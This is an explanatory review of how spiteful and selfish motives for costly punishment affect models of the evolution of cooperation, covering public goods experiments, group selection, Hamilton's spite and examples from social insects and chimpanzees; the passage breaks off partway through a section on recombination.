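# Spiteful and Selfish Punishers: How Motives for Costly Punishment Affect the Evolution of Cooperation

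## What is altruistic punishment, and why is its evolution a puzzle?

Altruistic punishment means accepting a loss to punish someone who does not cooperate, when the benefits go to others and do not make up for the punisher's loss. It interests economists, biologists and anthropologists because it may help to explain why humans, unusually, cooperate in large groups with non-relatives they may never meet again. According to one influential account, humans evolved a willingness to punish cheats even at a loss to themselves, and this willingness sustains cooperation among strangers. The models behind that account usually assume that punishers are themselves cooperators and punish only cheats. But people may also punish out of spite or rivalry, or for profit, and including such punishers can change the models' predictions.

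In this literature a cooperator is a player who pays to benefit a group or a partner. A defector takes the benefit without paying.

### The public goods game

Most of the evidence comes from a simple laboratory experiment, the public goods game. For example, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide, without consulting one another, how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of who contributed. Each token contributed therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the other three gain 1.2 in total.

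If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens, grows to 128 and pays each player 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player free rides while the other three contribute everything, the pot holds 60, grows to 96 and pays each player 24. The free rider also keeps the original 20, for a total of 44. A player earns more by holding tokens back, whatever the others do, so four players who care only about their own earnings will end with 20 each, although they could each have earned 32.

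Costly punishment adds another stage. After seeing who contributed what, a player can pay a fee of 1 token to fine another player 3 tokens. The fine goes back to the experimenter, so the punisher gains nothing directly. Suppose two of the three contributors spend 4 tokens each on punishing the free rider.

| Player | All contribute | One free rides | Two contributors punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributor who punishes | 32 | 24 | 20 |
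| Contributor who does not punish | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Free rider | 32 | 44 | 20 |
| Group total | 128 | 116 | 84 |

Free riding is no longer profitable, since the free rider ends up with 20 tokens and could have had 32 by contributing. The group could have achieved this by spending only 5 tokens in total on punishment, because a fine of 15 leaves the free rider with 29. But the highest earner is now the contributor who spent nothing on punishment. That player is a second-order free rider, someone who cooperates but leaves others to pay for punishing defectors. Punishment is itself a public good, since everyone gains when a defector starts cooperating but only the punishers pay for the punishment.

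How altruistic the two punishers have been depends on what happens next. If the same four people play again and the fine turns the free rider into a contributor, every contributor's earnings rise from 24 to 32 tokens. A punisher whose fee made the difference recovers the 4 tokens in a single round and gains another 4. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) analyzes such repeated games in general and concludes that punishing is often in the punisher's own interest under the conditions typical of laboratory experiments. If the group dissolves after the round, the extra tokens go to strangers.

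### Punishing people one will never meet again

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment that removed the selfish reasons for punishing. They had 240 students play in groups of four, with the payoffs of the example above, for six rounds without punishment and six with it. They reshuffled the groups after every round, and the players knew that no two of them would meet twice. Punishing therefore could not bring a player better treatment later.

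Sigmund's review *Punish or perish?* (2007) puts the average contribution at first at slightly over half of the endowment without punishment and close to 60 per cent with it. Without punishment, contributions then fell from round to round, and by the last round about three quarters of the players were giving 5 tokens or fewer. With punishment, contributions rose, and by the last round about three quarters of the players were giving 15 or more. Average income was still usually lower in the rounds with punishment, because fees and fines destroy tokens.

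*Explaining altruistic behavior in humans* (Gintis, Bowles and colleagues, 2003) reports that cooperators, those who contributed more than average, carried out 75 per cent of the punishment acts. The remaining quarter, carried out by other players, received little attention at the time. The best predictor of how heavily one player fined another was the gap between their contributions.

Without punishment, cooperation decays, which does not look like the behaviour of people who were selfish from the start. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *The nature of human altruism* (2003), explain the decay through conditional cooperation. Most people will contribute if they expect others to, but somewhat less than they expect. Players who begin by expecting contributions of 80 per cent give about 50 per cent on average. They then expect 50 per cent and give roughly 30, and contributions keep falling. Disappointed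 cooperators can retaliate only by stopping their contributions, which also hurts other cooperators, whereas punishment lets them target one person.

*The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (Bowles and Gintis, 1998) had already proposed a theory that fit these results. It drew on earlier experiments by Fehr and Gächter, in which players punished as much in the final round as before, when they had nothing left to gain from it. Bowles and Gintis defined strong reciprocity as a disposition to cooperate with cooperators and to punish defectors even when neither will be repaid. They contrasted it with reciprocal altruism, in which people help or retaliate because they expect a return in later dealings with the same partner. The 2002 experiment made the case for strong reciprocity much stronger because it removed these later dealings.

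### What moves a punisher and why the disposition evolved

Fehr and Gächter concluded that people punished defectors out of anger. Biologists call a motive like this a proximate cause. The behaviour's ultimate cause, or evolutionary function, is the reason natural selection or cultural change produced people who get angry enough to punish even when it leaves them worse off. Much confusion in this field comes from mixing up these two kinds of cause.

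Bowles and Gintis (2000), in a later version of their paper, distinguish the motive for punishing from its effect on fitness. In their model, a reciprocator gets a subjective satisfaction, ρ, from punishing a shirker. Watching a fellow member costs c, and the watcher catches a shirker with probability p. If the member being watched is certain to be shirking, a reciprocator will watch and punish when pρ is greater than c. This explains why reciprocators punish but not how the behaviour evolved, because satisfaction does not itself produce surviving descendants. The model therefore computes fitness separately to work out whether people with a positive ρ have as many surviving descendants as people without one.

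In "altruistic punishment", the word "altruistic" describes the consequences of the act. Fehr and Fischbacher define altruism as costly acts that confer economic benefits on others, whatever the motive. The social theorist Elster (2005) more cautiously calls such punishment altruistic "at least in its consequences". A player who punishes a free rider only to see them suffer still acts altruistically if the free rider's later partners benefit. This motive can be called psychological spite, a wish to make another person worse off, whatever its effect on fitness. Biologists use "spite" for behaviour that lowers the lifetime fitness of both actor and recipient, which evolves only under special conditions. Someone can be spiteful in either sense without being spiteful in the other.

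Similarly, Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, list several functions that punishment could serve, though an outside observer would see the same fee and fine in every case. Punishing might make the target or an onlooker more cooperative towards the punisher, or help the punisher's group against other groups. It might also improve the punisher's position relative to the target without changing anyone's behaviour.

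Some scientists doubt that punishing strangers has any function of its own. According to Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, biologists and evolutionary psychologists often argue that human psychology evolved in small groups, where people met repeatedly and reputations mattered, so punishing others benefited the punisher. The same psychology then leads people to punish in anonymous experiments, where it doesn't benefit them. Fehr and Henrich reply that people distinguish between the two situations quite well. They cite Fehr and Gächter (2000), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, in which players who could punish contributed 95 per cent of their endowment when groups stayed together and between 60 and 70 per cent in one-shot encounters. This is evidence that people can tell the situations apart, but they may still adjust their behaviour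 only partly, which would be enough to produce some punishment of strangers.

### Why punishers ought to disappear

Evolutionary game theory turns the question of function into arithmetic. The modeller imagines a large population in which each individual follows a fixed strategy, such as "contribute and never punish". Individuals meet, play and collect payoffs. Strategies with higher payoffs then become more common, either because their carriers have more offspring or because other people copy the successful. In the simplest version, with two strategies A and B and a fraction f of the population using A, the rate of change is

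df/dt = f(1 − f)(payoff of A − payoff of B).

The payoff difference sets the direction of change and much of its speed. The factor f(1 − f) makes change slow when either strategy is rare. Mutation, or experimentation when strategies spread culturally, keeps adding a few individuals with other strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everybody uses it, any rare alternative does worse and dies out.

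Altruistic punishers fail this test in two ways. As Sigmund writes, "They cannot invade; and they can be invaded." When punishers are rare, they must constantly pay to fine defectors, but each defector meets a punisher so seldom that the fines hardly matter, so the punishers die out. When nearly everyone is a punisher, defectors cannot invade because the whole group punishes them, but contributors who never punish can. While there are no defectors, these contributors earn as much as the punishers, and their numbers can grow by chance. Each time a stray defector appears, the punishers pay a little to fine it and the non-punishers pay nothing. Eventually too few punishers remain to deter defectors, who return and displace both kinds of contributor.

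Punishing the second-order free riders as well only moves the problem up a level, to people who punish defectors but not the non-punishers. At each higher level, there are fewer occasions on which someone's failure to punish would be noticeable. Sigmund adds that experiments have not found evidence of such higher-order punishment.

The same difficulty undermines a 2002 proposal by the evolutionary psychologists Price, Cosmides and Tooby that the motive to punish evolved to remove the advantage free riders would otherwise have over contributors. Punishment does remove it in the worked example, where the free rider and the punishers both finish with 20. But Gintis and colleagues object that punishers also compete with players other than the target. The contributor who did not punish finishes with 24, and over time that player's type replaces the punishers. This objection holds when everyone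 in the group competes with everyone else, but it would be weaker if the punisher's main rival were the target.

### The model of Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson

In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson published what became the standard answer, which relies on competition between groups. Biologists had long been sceptical of such arguments because defectors usually spread within a group much faster than groups replace one another. The 2003 model avoids this problem because the two kinds of altruism, contributing and punishing, differ greatly in how much they disadvantage the altruist.

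In a group with only contributors and defectors, contributing costs c and produces a benefit b, which the whole group shares. If a fraction x contributes, a contributor earns bx − c and a defector earns bx. The contributor earns c less whether defectors are rare or common.

Next add punishers, a fraction y of the group. They contribute, and they also fine every defector. If everybody punished, a defector would lose p in fines, and a punisher in a group made up otherwise of defectors would pay k in fees. The payoffs become:

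- contributor: b(x + y) − c
- defector: b(x + y) − py
- punisher: b(x + y) − c − k(1 − x − y)

Contributors now do better than defectors whenever py is greater than c. Punishers do worse than plain contributors by k(1 − x − y), where 1 − x − y is the share of defectors, so this disadvantage shrinks towards zero as defectors become rare. Gintis and colleagues call this "a deep asymmetry between altruistic cooperation and altruistic punishment".

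The asymmetry is large in the model's baseline case, where contributing lowers an individual's payoff by 0.2, punishing lowers it by 0.2 and being punished lowers it by 0.8. Contributors who don't punish do better than defectors once punishers make up more than a quarter of the group (0.2 divided by 0.8). If the group contains only punishers and defectors, punishers do better once their share, y, passes 40 per cent, the point at which 0.8y exceeds 0.2 + 0.2(1 − y). Below that they do worse, and a lone punisher among defectors is behind by about 0.4. The model also includes a 2 per cent chance that someone who means to contribute fails to do so by mistake, so even in a group with no real defectors, punishers lose about 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.004, by punishing. Contributors in a group without punishment are behind defectors by 0.2, which is fifty times as much.

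The four researchers then simulated 128 groups, starting with one group of all punishers and 127 of all defectors. They ran the following cycle for 2,000 periods, each representing roughly a year.

1. Members contribute or defect, with the 2 per cent error rate, and punishers fine whoever defected.
2. Each person compares payoffs with someone else, nearly always a member of the same group, and with probability 0.01 a member of another. The chance of copying the other person is that person's payoff divided by the sum of the two payoffs. Somebody earning 0.8 who meets somebody earning 1 switches with a probability of about 56 per cent; at 0.996 against 1 it is almost a coin toss.
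3. Groups pair off at random, and with probability 0.015 a pair comes into conflict. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, in proportion to the difference, and the winner replaces the loser.
4. With probability 0.01 a person switches to another strategy at random.

Contributions in this simulation don't raise anyone's individual payoff and only help the group win. Replacing a defeated group need not mean killing its members, who may disband and join the winners, as Alex Mesoudi notes in *Model 11*, a tutorial that rebuilds the simulation in computer code.

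Without punishers, cooperation stayed common only in groups of fewer than about ten people. With punishers, it stayed common in groups of several dozen. Selection between groups was equally weak in both cases, but it could sustain cooperation in the larger groups because, when a group has few defectors, contributors who don't punish replace punishers only slowly. Occasional conflicts between groups are then enough to offset the loss of punishers.

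This argument assumes that punishers bear no cost when nobody defects. If they must keep watch all the time or maintain a reputation for toughness, a fixed cost remains and punishment's advantage over simple cooperation narrows. The argument also makes the generous assumption that one whole group of punishers exists from the outset. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) later addressed that gap with punishers who act together, and only when enough of them are present to make it worthwhile. Sigmund accepts that conflict between groups was probably frequent in early human history and finds it a plausible source of courage and comradeship, but a less convincing origin of behavior in economic games, where concerns about fairness are at work.

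Selection between groups is also not the only proposed explanation. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) combines it with the option to stay out of the joint project, which other modellers had studied on its own. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without competition between groups.

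### Who the punishers are

Many of these models assume that the people who punish also cooperate. In the 2003 model, a punisher is by definition someone who contributes and fines only defectors. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* makes this assumption explicit and leaves out punishers who do not contribute. Raihani and Bshary find the same link between cooperating and punishing in much of the theoretical literature, and connect it with the idea that both behaviours come from a single taste for fairness.

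Contributing and punishing are separate choices in the game. A player can contribute or defect, and can punish nobody, only defectors, only cooperators or everybody, which gives eight possible strategies. The 2003 model includes three of them. It leaves out the selfish punisher, a defector who punishes other defectors, and every strategy that involves antisocial punishment, the experimenters' term for punishing cooperators. Some of the missing types appear in experiments. In a one-shot public goods game that Raihani and Bshary cite, free riders punished as much as cooperators did.

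## When can natural selection favour paying to harm others?

A punisher with no interest in cooperation accepts a loss only to make someone else worse off, and it is hard to see how evolution could preserve such a trait. Altruism helps someone who may carry the same genes, but spite seems to help nobody. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how altruism towards relatives can evolve, but he thought then that natural selection could not favour spite. Discussions with the theorist George Price changed his mind, and in 1970 he described how it could. *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001) sets out his reasoning and reviews the search for examples.

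According to Hamilton's rule, an altruistic act spreads when rb > c, where c is the cost to the actor's reproduction, b is the benefit to the recipient's and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is most familiar as a measure of kinship, with a value of one half for full siblings, but more exactly it measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes. A random stranger has a relatedness of zero. If someone is less likely than average to carry the actor's genes, r is negative, and harming them can make those genes more common by making competing versions rarer. When the recipient loses h, the rule becomes −rh > c, so if r = −0.25, the harm must be more than four times the cost.

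Kinship alone rarely makes r very negative. Non-relatives usually make up so much of the population that they are, on average, almost genetically identical to the population average. If an animal has ten full siblings in a population of 1,000, its relatedness to the rest is only about −0.005, so selection would favour harming a non-relative only if the victim's fitness loss were more than about 200 times the fitness cost to the animal. Hamilton therefore doubted that spite mattered much in nature.

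### Harming one of a few rivals

Very small populations offer another route. Suppose N individuals compete only with one another, so that what counts is how each one's payoff compares with the average of the other N − 1. One of them pays c to make a single rival lose h. The actor's payoff falls by c, while the average payoff of the others falls by h/(N − 1). The actor therefore gains ground if h/(N − 1) is greater than c, or

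h > (N − 1)c.

This is Hamilton's rule again, with a relatedness of −1/(N − 1) between the actor and everyone else.

| Competitors | Harm needed per token spent | Effect of a fee of 1 and a fine of 3 on the actor's relative payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 1 | gains 2 |
| 4 | more than 3 | no change |
| 100 | more than 99 | loses about 0.97 |

So the usual laboratory terms, a fee of 1 for a fine of 3, break even exactly in a group of four whose members compete only with each other. In the public goods game described earlier, three contributors had 24 tokens each and the free rider had 44. Each contributor was therefore 6.67 tokens behind the average of the other three players. If one contributor alone spends 4 tokens to fine the free rider 12, that contributor drops to 20 tokens and the average of the others drops to 26.67, so the gap is still 6.67.

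Meanwhile, a contributor who did not punish goes from 6.67 tokens behind the others' average to 1.33 behind. Harming a rival helps all the victim's other competitors, including those who paid nothing, so in any group larger than two, others can free-ride on this kind of punishment.

Harming others is selfish rather than spiteful if it increases the actor's own number of surviving offspring. Patel et al. (2020) show that this is the only reason selection favours harming rivals at random in a small population. The harm reduces competition, and the population is small enough for the actor to get a noticeable share of the benefit. Evolutionary spite requires the actor to pick out victims who are less genetically similar to it than those who benefit from the harm.

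One example in Patel et al. is the "super-territory". In the 1970s biologists suggested that animals might spitefully hold more land than they need, at some cost to themselves, to stop others from breeding. Patel et al. calculate the same best territory size as the earlier modellers, which is larger in smaller populations, but they attribute the benefit to the holder's own offspring facing less competition for space. In many game models, "spite" more loosely means any act that lowers both players' payoffs in the game, even if the actor has more descendants as a result.

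### Local competition

Few populations are as small as four, but individuals in a large population can still compete mainly with their neighbours. Gardner and West (2004) showed in *Spite and the scale of competition* that this local competition favours spite, and that earlier models in which spite evolved had often assumed local competition without stating it. Biologists already knew that local competition can weaken or remove selection for altruism between relatives, because a relative who receives help may then take a place that another relative needed.

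The condition for N competitors extends easily. Let a be the share of competition that takes place within the group, with the rest spread over a population so large that one act hardly changes its average. Harming one member lowers the group's average payoff, actor included, by (c + h)/N. The actor gains if a(c + h)/N is greater than c, which rearranges to

h > (N/a − 1)c.

When all competition is within the group, a is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. In a group of four with half its competition outside, the harm must be more than seven times the cost. With nine tenths outside, it must be more than 39 times the cost. As a approaches zero, the required harm grows without limit. The ratio N/a works as an effective number of rivals, so two people who compete half with each other and half with outsiders need the same ratio of harm to cost as a closed group of four.

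Cultural evolution can make competition very local, because people tend to copy those they know. In the 2003 simulation by Boyd and colleagues, a was 0.99 and the fine was four times the fee. By this formula, harming a fellow member would have raised the punisher's standing only in groups of four or fewer. Punishment sustained cooperation in far larger groups, where punishers could not gain from the harm itself.

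Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, tested the prediction on a bacterium, some strains of which produce costly toxins that kill other strains. The toxin-producing strains did better when competition was local than when it was global, and when neighbours were moderately related than when they were highly related. This fits the theory, because a toxin is useless to a cell surrounded only by its own strain.

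### Marks and reputations

Relatedness can be strongly negative if individuals can recognise who does not share their trait. Suppose a fraction x of a large population carries a visible marker, and each carrier pays c to inflict h on anyone it meets who lacks the marker. When individuals meet at random, a carrier encounters a non-carrier with probability 1 − x and so loses (1 − x)c on average. A non-carrier encounters a carrier with probability x and loses xh. Carriers do better when xh is greater than (1 − x)c, or

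x/(1 − x) > c/h.

If carriers of a spiteful trait pay a fee of 1 to impose a fine of 3 on each non-carrier they meet, selection favours them only when they make up more than a quarter of the population. At 10 per cent, carriers lose an average of 0.9 per encounter and non-carriers lose 0.3. At 50 per cent, carriers lose 0.5 and non-carriers lose 1.5, and the carriers' advantage keeps growing as non-carriers become rarer. Hamilton derived an equivalent threshold in 1971.

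This kind of spite resembles altruistic punishment, which also does badly when rare and reduces fitness little when common. It also has a similar weakness. The calculation assumes that everyone with the marker harms those without it, but a carrier who harmed nobody would escape attack without losing fitness by attacking others, and would do better than the rest until no victims remained.

Red fire ant workers with a certain version of one gene kill queens that lack that version, apparently because they can identify such queens directly. The workers are sterile, so the killing doesn't reduce how many offspring they have. Foster and colleagues regard this as the clearest case of the kind of spite that Hamilton described.

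*The coevolution of recognition and social behavior* (Forber and Smead, 2016) reports that the ability to recognise others can evolve and remain stable when individuals use it to decide whom to harm, but deteriorates when they use it to decide whom to help. *The Evolution of Spite, Recognition, and Morality* (Forber and Smead, 2016) finds that recognition can support both spite and altruism, but that some recognition abilities can evolve only alongside spite. If so, an ability that people now use to single out cheats may have first spread because it helped those who had it to harm others.

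In *Evolution of spite through indirect reciprocity* (2004), Johnstone and Bshary proposed a different route. Indirect reciprocity means that how an individual treats one partner affects how onlookers later treat it. It is usually used to explain generosity, but they applied it to aggression. If onlookers are less likely to attack an individual they have seen harming another to its own detriment, the harmful act can benefit the actor overall. For example, if the actor loses 1 by harming another and would lose 3 by being attacked, it recovers its loss on average when the act prevents an attack one time in three. This route does not need a tiny group or a marker, but it does need onlookers who will meet the actor again, and anonymous experiments deliberately remove them. It also makes the behaviour selfish over a lifetime, even if each act looks spiteful.

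### How spite can produce fair offers

The ultimatum game is a standard test of fairness. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer should offer as little as possible. In experiments, many people offer something close to half, and many reject low offers. Researchers often interpret these rejections as altruistic punishment of unfairness, but a spiteful player would also reject low offers, because doing so costs the proposer much more than it costs the responder.

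*The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) models a simplified ultimatum game in which proposers either split the sum equally or keep 90 per cent. Each player takes both roles once and follows one of four strategies. Unfair players make low offers and accept anything. Fair enforcers offer half and reject low offers. Fair but undemanding players offer half and accept anything, which saves them the cost of rejecting. Spiteful players make low offers but reject low offers.

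When two unfair players meet, each earns 0.9 as proposer and 0.1 as responder, for a total of 1. When a spiteful player meets an unfair one, the spiteful player earns 0.9 as proposer but rejects the unfair player's offer of 0.1, so the unfair player earns only 0.1. The spiteful player gives up 0.1 to reduce the unfair player's payoff by 0.9, nine times as much. By the formula for N competitors, a lone spiteful player earns more than the unfair players when the population is smaller than ten.

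Forber and Smead modelled the effect with a general parameter, r, rather than population size. The parameter r is the probability that a player meets someone with a different strategy instead of a random member of the population. Spite can invade a population of unfair players when r is greater than 1/9, the value for a population of ten. Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations from random starting points for each value of r.

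| r | All players unfair | Fair enforcers with fair but undemanding players | Spiteful with fair but undemanding players | Average share of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

Fair offers survive alongside spite because they are the only offers that spiteful responders accept. A spiteful player also gains nothing by rejecting an equal split, since both players lose the same amount. When Forber and Smead added a small rate of mutation, populations with no bias towards meeting different types always ended up almost entirely unfair, with only about 0.1 per cent of offers fair. With a bias of r = 0.15, 47 per cent of offers were fair. Making players more likely to meet their own type, which helps altruism in many models, had almost no effect.

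This fairness substantially lowers the average payoff. At r = 0.15, the equations predict a mixed population that is about 54 per cent spiteful, with an average payoff of about 0.76, compared with 1 in an entirely unfair population. The loss comes from meetings between two spiteful players, the only meetings in which anyone rejects an offer. Forber and Smead do not regard these rejections as punishment, because low offers are so common that a responder has no expectation of fairness to enforce.

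Holding r constant is also a generous assumption. It implies that even if a large population has only a handful of spiteful players, every unfair player meets one of them in at least a fraction r of its encounters. So few players could not take part in that many encounters. Forber and Smead acknowledge that in reality r might change with the mix of strategies.

Partner choice could produce such lopsided meetings. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (2021) describes a model in which players choose whom to visit and copy partners who do better. Everyone prefers to visit social players, so spiteful players meet only social ones, while social players meet both kinds. Suppose a social player earns 1 from another social player and 0.1 from a spiteful one, and the spiteful player earns 0.9 from the encounter. A lone spiteful player then averages 0.9. If its partner has one other link, to a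 social player, the partner averages 0.55 and may copy the spite. If eight more social players visit the partner, its average rises to 0.91 and it has no reason to switch. In this model, partner choice gives spiteful players social partners to harm, although biologists often expect it to protect cooperators.

In another 2014 model, Forber and Smead found that raising the benefits of prosocial behaviour can increase the fitness of spiteful individuals relative to prosocial ones. In a small population, giving a partner a larger benefit also makes that partner a stronger rival. Heydon (2023) has since re-examined this result in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*.

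More recent models add prejudice and scarcity to the ultimatum game. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) divides players into prejudiced and unprejudiced. Prejudiced players raise low offers and lower high demands when they play one another, and treat everyone else worse than they would under their basic strategy. With a low offer of 0.1 and a high one of 0.5, spite stays negligible until these adjustments reach 0.2, then jumps. When selection is strong and the population is 100, about half the players end up with a spiteful strategy.

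At an adjustment of 0.25, a prejudiced spiteful player offers a fellow prejudiced player 0.35 and demands only 0.25, so two such players accept each other's offers. Below the threshold of 0.2, the offer is still less than the demand, and they reject each other. Above it, prejudice works like the marker described earlier, because prejudiced players spare one another and harm outsiders. In the larger populations, almost everyone ends up prejudiced, so although half the population may have a spiteful strategy, few of them still have anyone to harm. The sharp rise in spite also depends on favouring one's own kind. Patra and colleagues did not see it when prejudice consisted only of hostility to outsiders.

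In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) study a proposer who owns a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and repeatedly bargains with the same responder over harvesting it. An accepted offer depletes the resource and a rejected one lets it recover. If the resource regrows fast, fair division prevails and spite stays low. If it regrows slowly, it recovers only when bargaining fails. Low offers and rejections then dominate while the resource is depleted, which allows it to recover, and fair offers return until they deplete it again. This behaviour is also only loosely spiteful, because the players who go without a deal may gain from the recovery later.

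Evolution could also act on the motive instead of on a fixed strategy. In a 1999 model by the economists Huck and Oechssler, summarised in *Punishment and the Potency of Group Selection*, some players enjoy reducing others' payoffs, and this guides their moves. These "vengeful" players can survive and spread if the damage they do is large enough relative to the payoff they give up. Psychological spite could therefore evolve without reducing the fitness of the people who have it.

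### Did punishment begin as spite?

Forber and Smead draw a broader hypothesis from these results in *Punishment: What Is It Good For?* (2018), an essay for general readers. They suggest that harming others evolved first because it brought a relative advantage, and that people later used it to enforce cooperation and other norms, the reverse of the order in most accounts.

If spite came first, punishers would not need later gains in cooperation to make up for their costs, and second-order free riders would threaten them less. This argument is strongest for pairs of rivals. In a larger group, a bystander who doesn't punish gains most from the harm, as the public goods example showed, unless a marker or reputation directs the benefit back to the punisher.

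The hypothesis that punishment originally served to harm rivals would also explain why so much of it does no good. Forber and Smead point out that people punish when it is ineffective, punish some groups more than others and use punishment to maintain oppressive norms. In experiments, some players punish cooperators. Other theories can explain these facts too. Raihani and Bshary argue that seemingly spiteful punishment serves competition today, which requires no claim about which use came first. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) found both fair-minded and spiteful people among those who reject offers, so a rejection alone does not reveal its motive.

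The step from spite to enforcement also needs an explanation. Spiteful individuals harm rivals or outsiders whatever they have done, whereas enforcers harm people for particular acts and stop when they comply. Selection would have to favour targeting acts over targeting types of people, most plausibly because the punisher gains more from a victim who changes their behaviour than from one who merely suffers.

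In bacteria, the two kinds of target can coincide. *Spite versus Cheats* (2012) reports experiments on the same species that Inglis and colleagues used. Cooperating strains release a substance that collects iron for the whole colony, while some mutants use the iron without making the substance. In these experiments the mutants were always vulnerable to the cooperators' toxin, so producing the toxin punished cheating. In the accompanying theory, cooperators who punished could outdo cooperators who did not once they were fairly common, but they could not spread when rare. Theory suggests that a single genetic package linking cooperation and punishment can spread when rare. An ancestral habit of harming would still need some way to become common.

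### Spite in animals

Evidence that evolutionary spite is common in nature would support the spite-first hypothesis, but there are very few proven cases. Hamilton set aside several candidates. Male bowerbirds wreck one another's courtship structures, which reduces their competitors' success. The first corn earworm caterpillar in an ear of maize eats all later arrivals, even when there is enough food for two. Hamilton suggested that this habit dates from an ancestral maize with smaller ears. Gulls that kill neighbours' chicks without eating them lose energy but face less competition. In 1994 the biologist Laurent Keller and colleagues concluded that spiteful animals were "still to be discovered".

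Spite is difficult to prove because an animal that harms another today may benefit years later. Sterile insects remove this uncertainty, and Foster and colleagues found their examples among them. Honeybee workers, which cannot mate but can lay eggs that develop into males, eat the eggs of other workers. E. O. Wilson had shown in 1975 that such harm can evolve if it benefits a third party more closely related to the actor than the victim is. A worker's relatedness is about 0.15 on average to another worker's son and 0.25 to a son of the queen. The colony rears a brother for each nephew killed, so killing nephews helps spread the worker's genes. In several other species of social insect, workers kill their brothers (0.25), which lets the colony raise more sisters (0.75).

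These findings do little to explain human punishers. The worker gives up almost no reproduction of its own, and in the bee and brother-killing cases close relatives benefit. People in experiments pay a third of the loss they inflict, and any benefit goes to strangers. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) describes evolutionary spite as extraordinarily rare and notes that harming others is seldom the best way to help one's relatives.

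Chimpanzees are a more relevant comparison because they are among our closest living relatives. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, let captive chimpanzees knock food away from another chimpanzee. They did so when the other chimpanzee had stolen the food from them, but not when the arrangement merely left them worse off than the other animal. Jensen and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees, unlike humans, do not mind a disadvantageous outcome in itself.

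The experiment tested psychological spite, not effects on lifetime fitness, but it is still relevant to whether spite evolved before punishment. Retaliating against a thief is already a response to another individual's behaviour, and it may protect the retaliator's food in future. Human punishment could have grown out of such self-defence, extended to wrongs done to others, without an earlier stage of spite. Forber and Smead could reply that spite evolved in human ancestors after they split from the chimpanzee line. They note that early humans probably lived in small groups, where natural selection favours harming a rival. But small groups also favour retaliation, because a thief who suffers for stealing is likely to meet the same victim again.

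## What happens to cooperation when defectors punish other defectors?

Most models of altruistic punishment link it to cooperation, so whatever favours one also favours the other. If the two can evolve separately, punishment might disappear, or it might survive among defectors, who benefit when everyone else cooperates.

### Cooperating and punishing as separate traits

In another 2004 paper, *Cooperation and Punishment, Especially in Humans*, Andy Gardner and Stuart West asked when selection would increase an individual's tendency to punish, without assuming that punishers also cooperate more. They concluded that this happens only when individuals who punish more receive enough extra cooperation to cover the cost of punishing.

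Suppose that being helped is worth 3 and that fining a partner who refuses to help costs 1. If partners help everyone half the time, someone who never punishes averages 1.5 per encounter, while someone who always punishes refusals averages 1, because they pay for a fine in the other half. If partners know who punishes, and help punishers more often but still help non-punishers half the time, punishers do better once they are helped in more than 62.5 per cent of encounters. *When Punishment Pays*, which also treats cooperating and punishing as separate decisions, relies on repeated play to produce this extra cooperation. It does not arise in anonymous encounters between strangers.

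In Gardner and West's analysis, the direct effect of higher relatedness between partners is to make punishment harder to select for, because the victim is more likely to share the punisher's genes.

The remaining possibility is that punishers gain indirectly, from living in groups where few people come and go. *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity?* (Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues, 2007) models this mathematically. The population has a very large number of groups with N members each. An individual who helps loses c and gives its neighbours a total benefit of b. An individual who punishes then harms neighbours who did not help, losing up to k itself and doing them up to h of harm in total. These gains and losses change how many offspring each individual produces. A fraction m of the young migrate to other groups, and only N young in each group find a place.

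The young also mate before they settle, which allows recombination: an offspring can inherit helping from one parent and punishing from the other. If the two traits are completely linked, so that an individual inherits both or neither, strong reciprocators can spread from a tiny initial number when

R(h + 2k + c) > c + k.

Here R is the relatedness between members of a group, which is higher when groups are small and few young migrate.

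The benefit of cooperation, b, does not appear in this condition because two effects of helping cancel exactly in this model. Helping lets neighbours raise more young, but those young compete for the same N places as the young of the helper and its relatives. Strong reciprocators spread because they reduce the reproduction of everyone who is not a strong reciprocator, which leaves more room for their own kind. Helping serves as a badge that identifies them, like the visible marker in the earlier example, and any other badge that always went with punishing would work as well. Lehmann and colleagues compare strong reciprocators to the fire ant workers that kill queens lacking a particular gene.

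One illustrative case has groups of ten. Helping and punishing each reduce the actor's reproduction by 1 per cent of the normal level, the benefit of helping is 20 per cent and the harm from punishment is 50 per cent. According to the paper's formulas, strong reciprocity can spread when rare if less than about 47 per cent of the young migrate. When migration is below about 21 per cent, the strong reciprocator also has more surviving offspring of its own, so its behaviour is selfish. Its behaviour is altruistic only between those two rates, where the gain goes to its relatives.

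### What happens without the link

When recombination separates the traits, the conditions change. If selection is weak and a share y of the population punishes, helping spreads when

yh > c,

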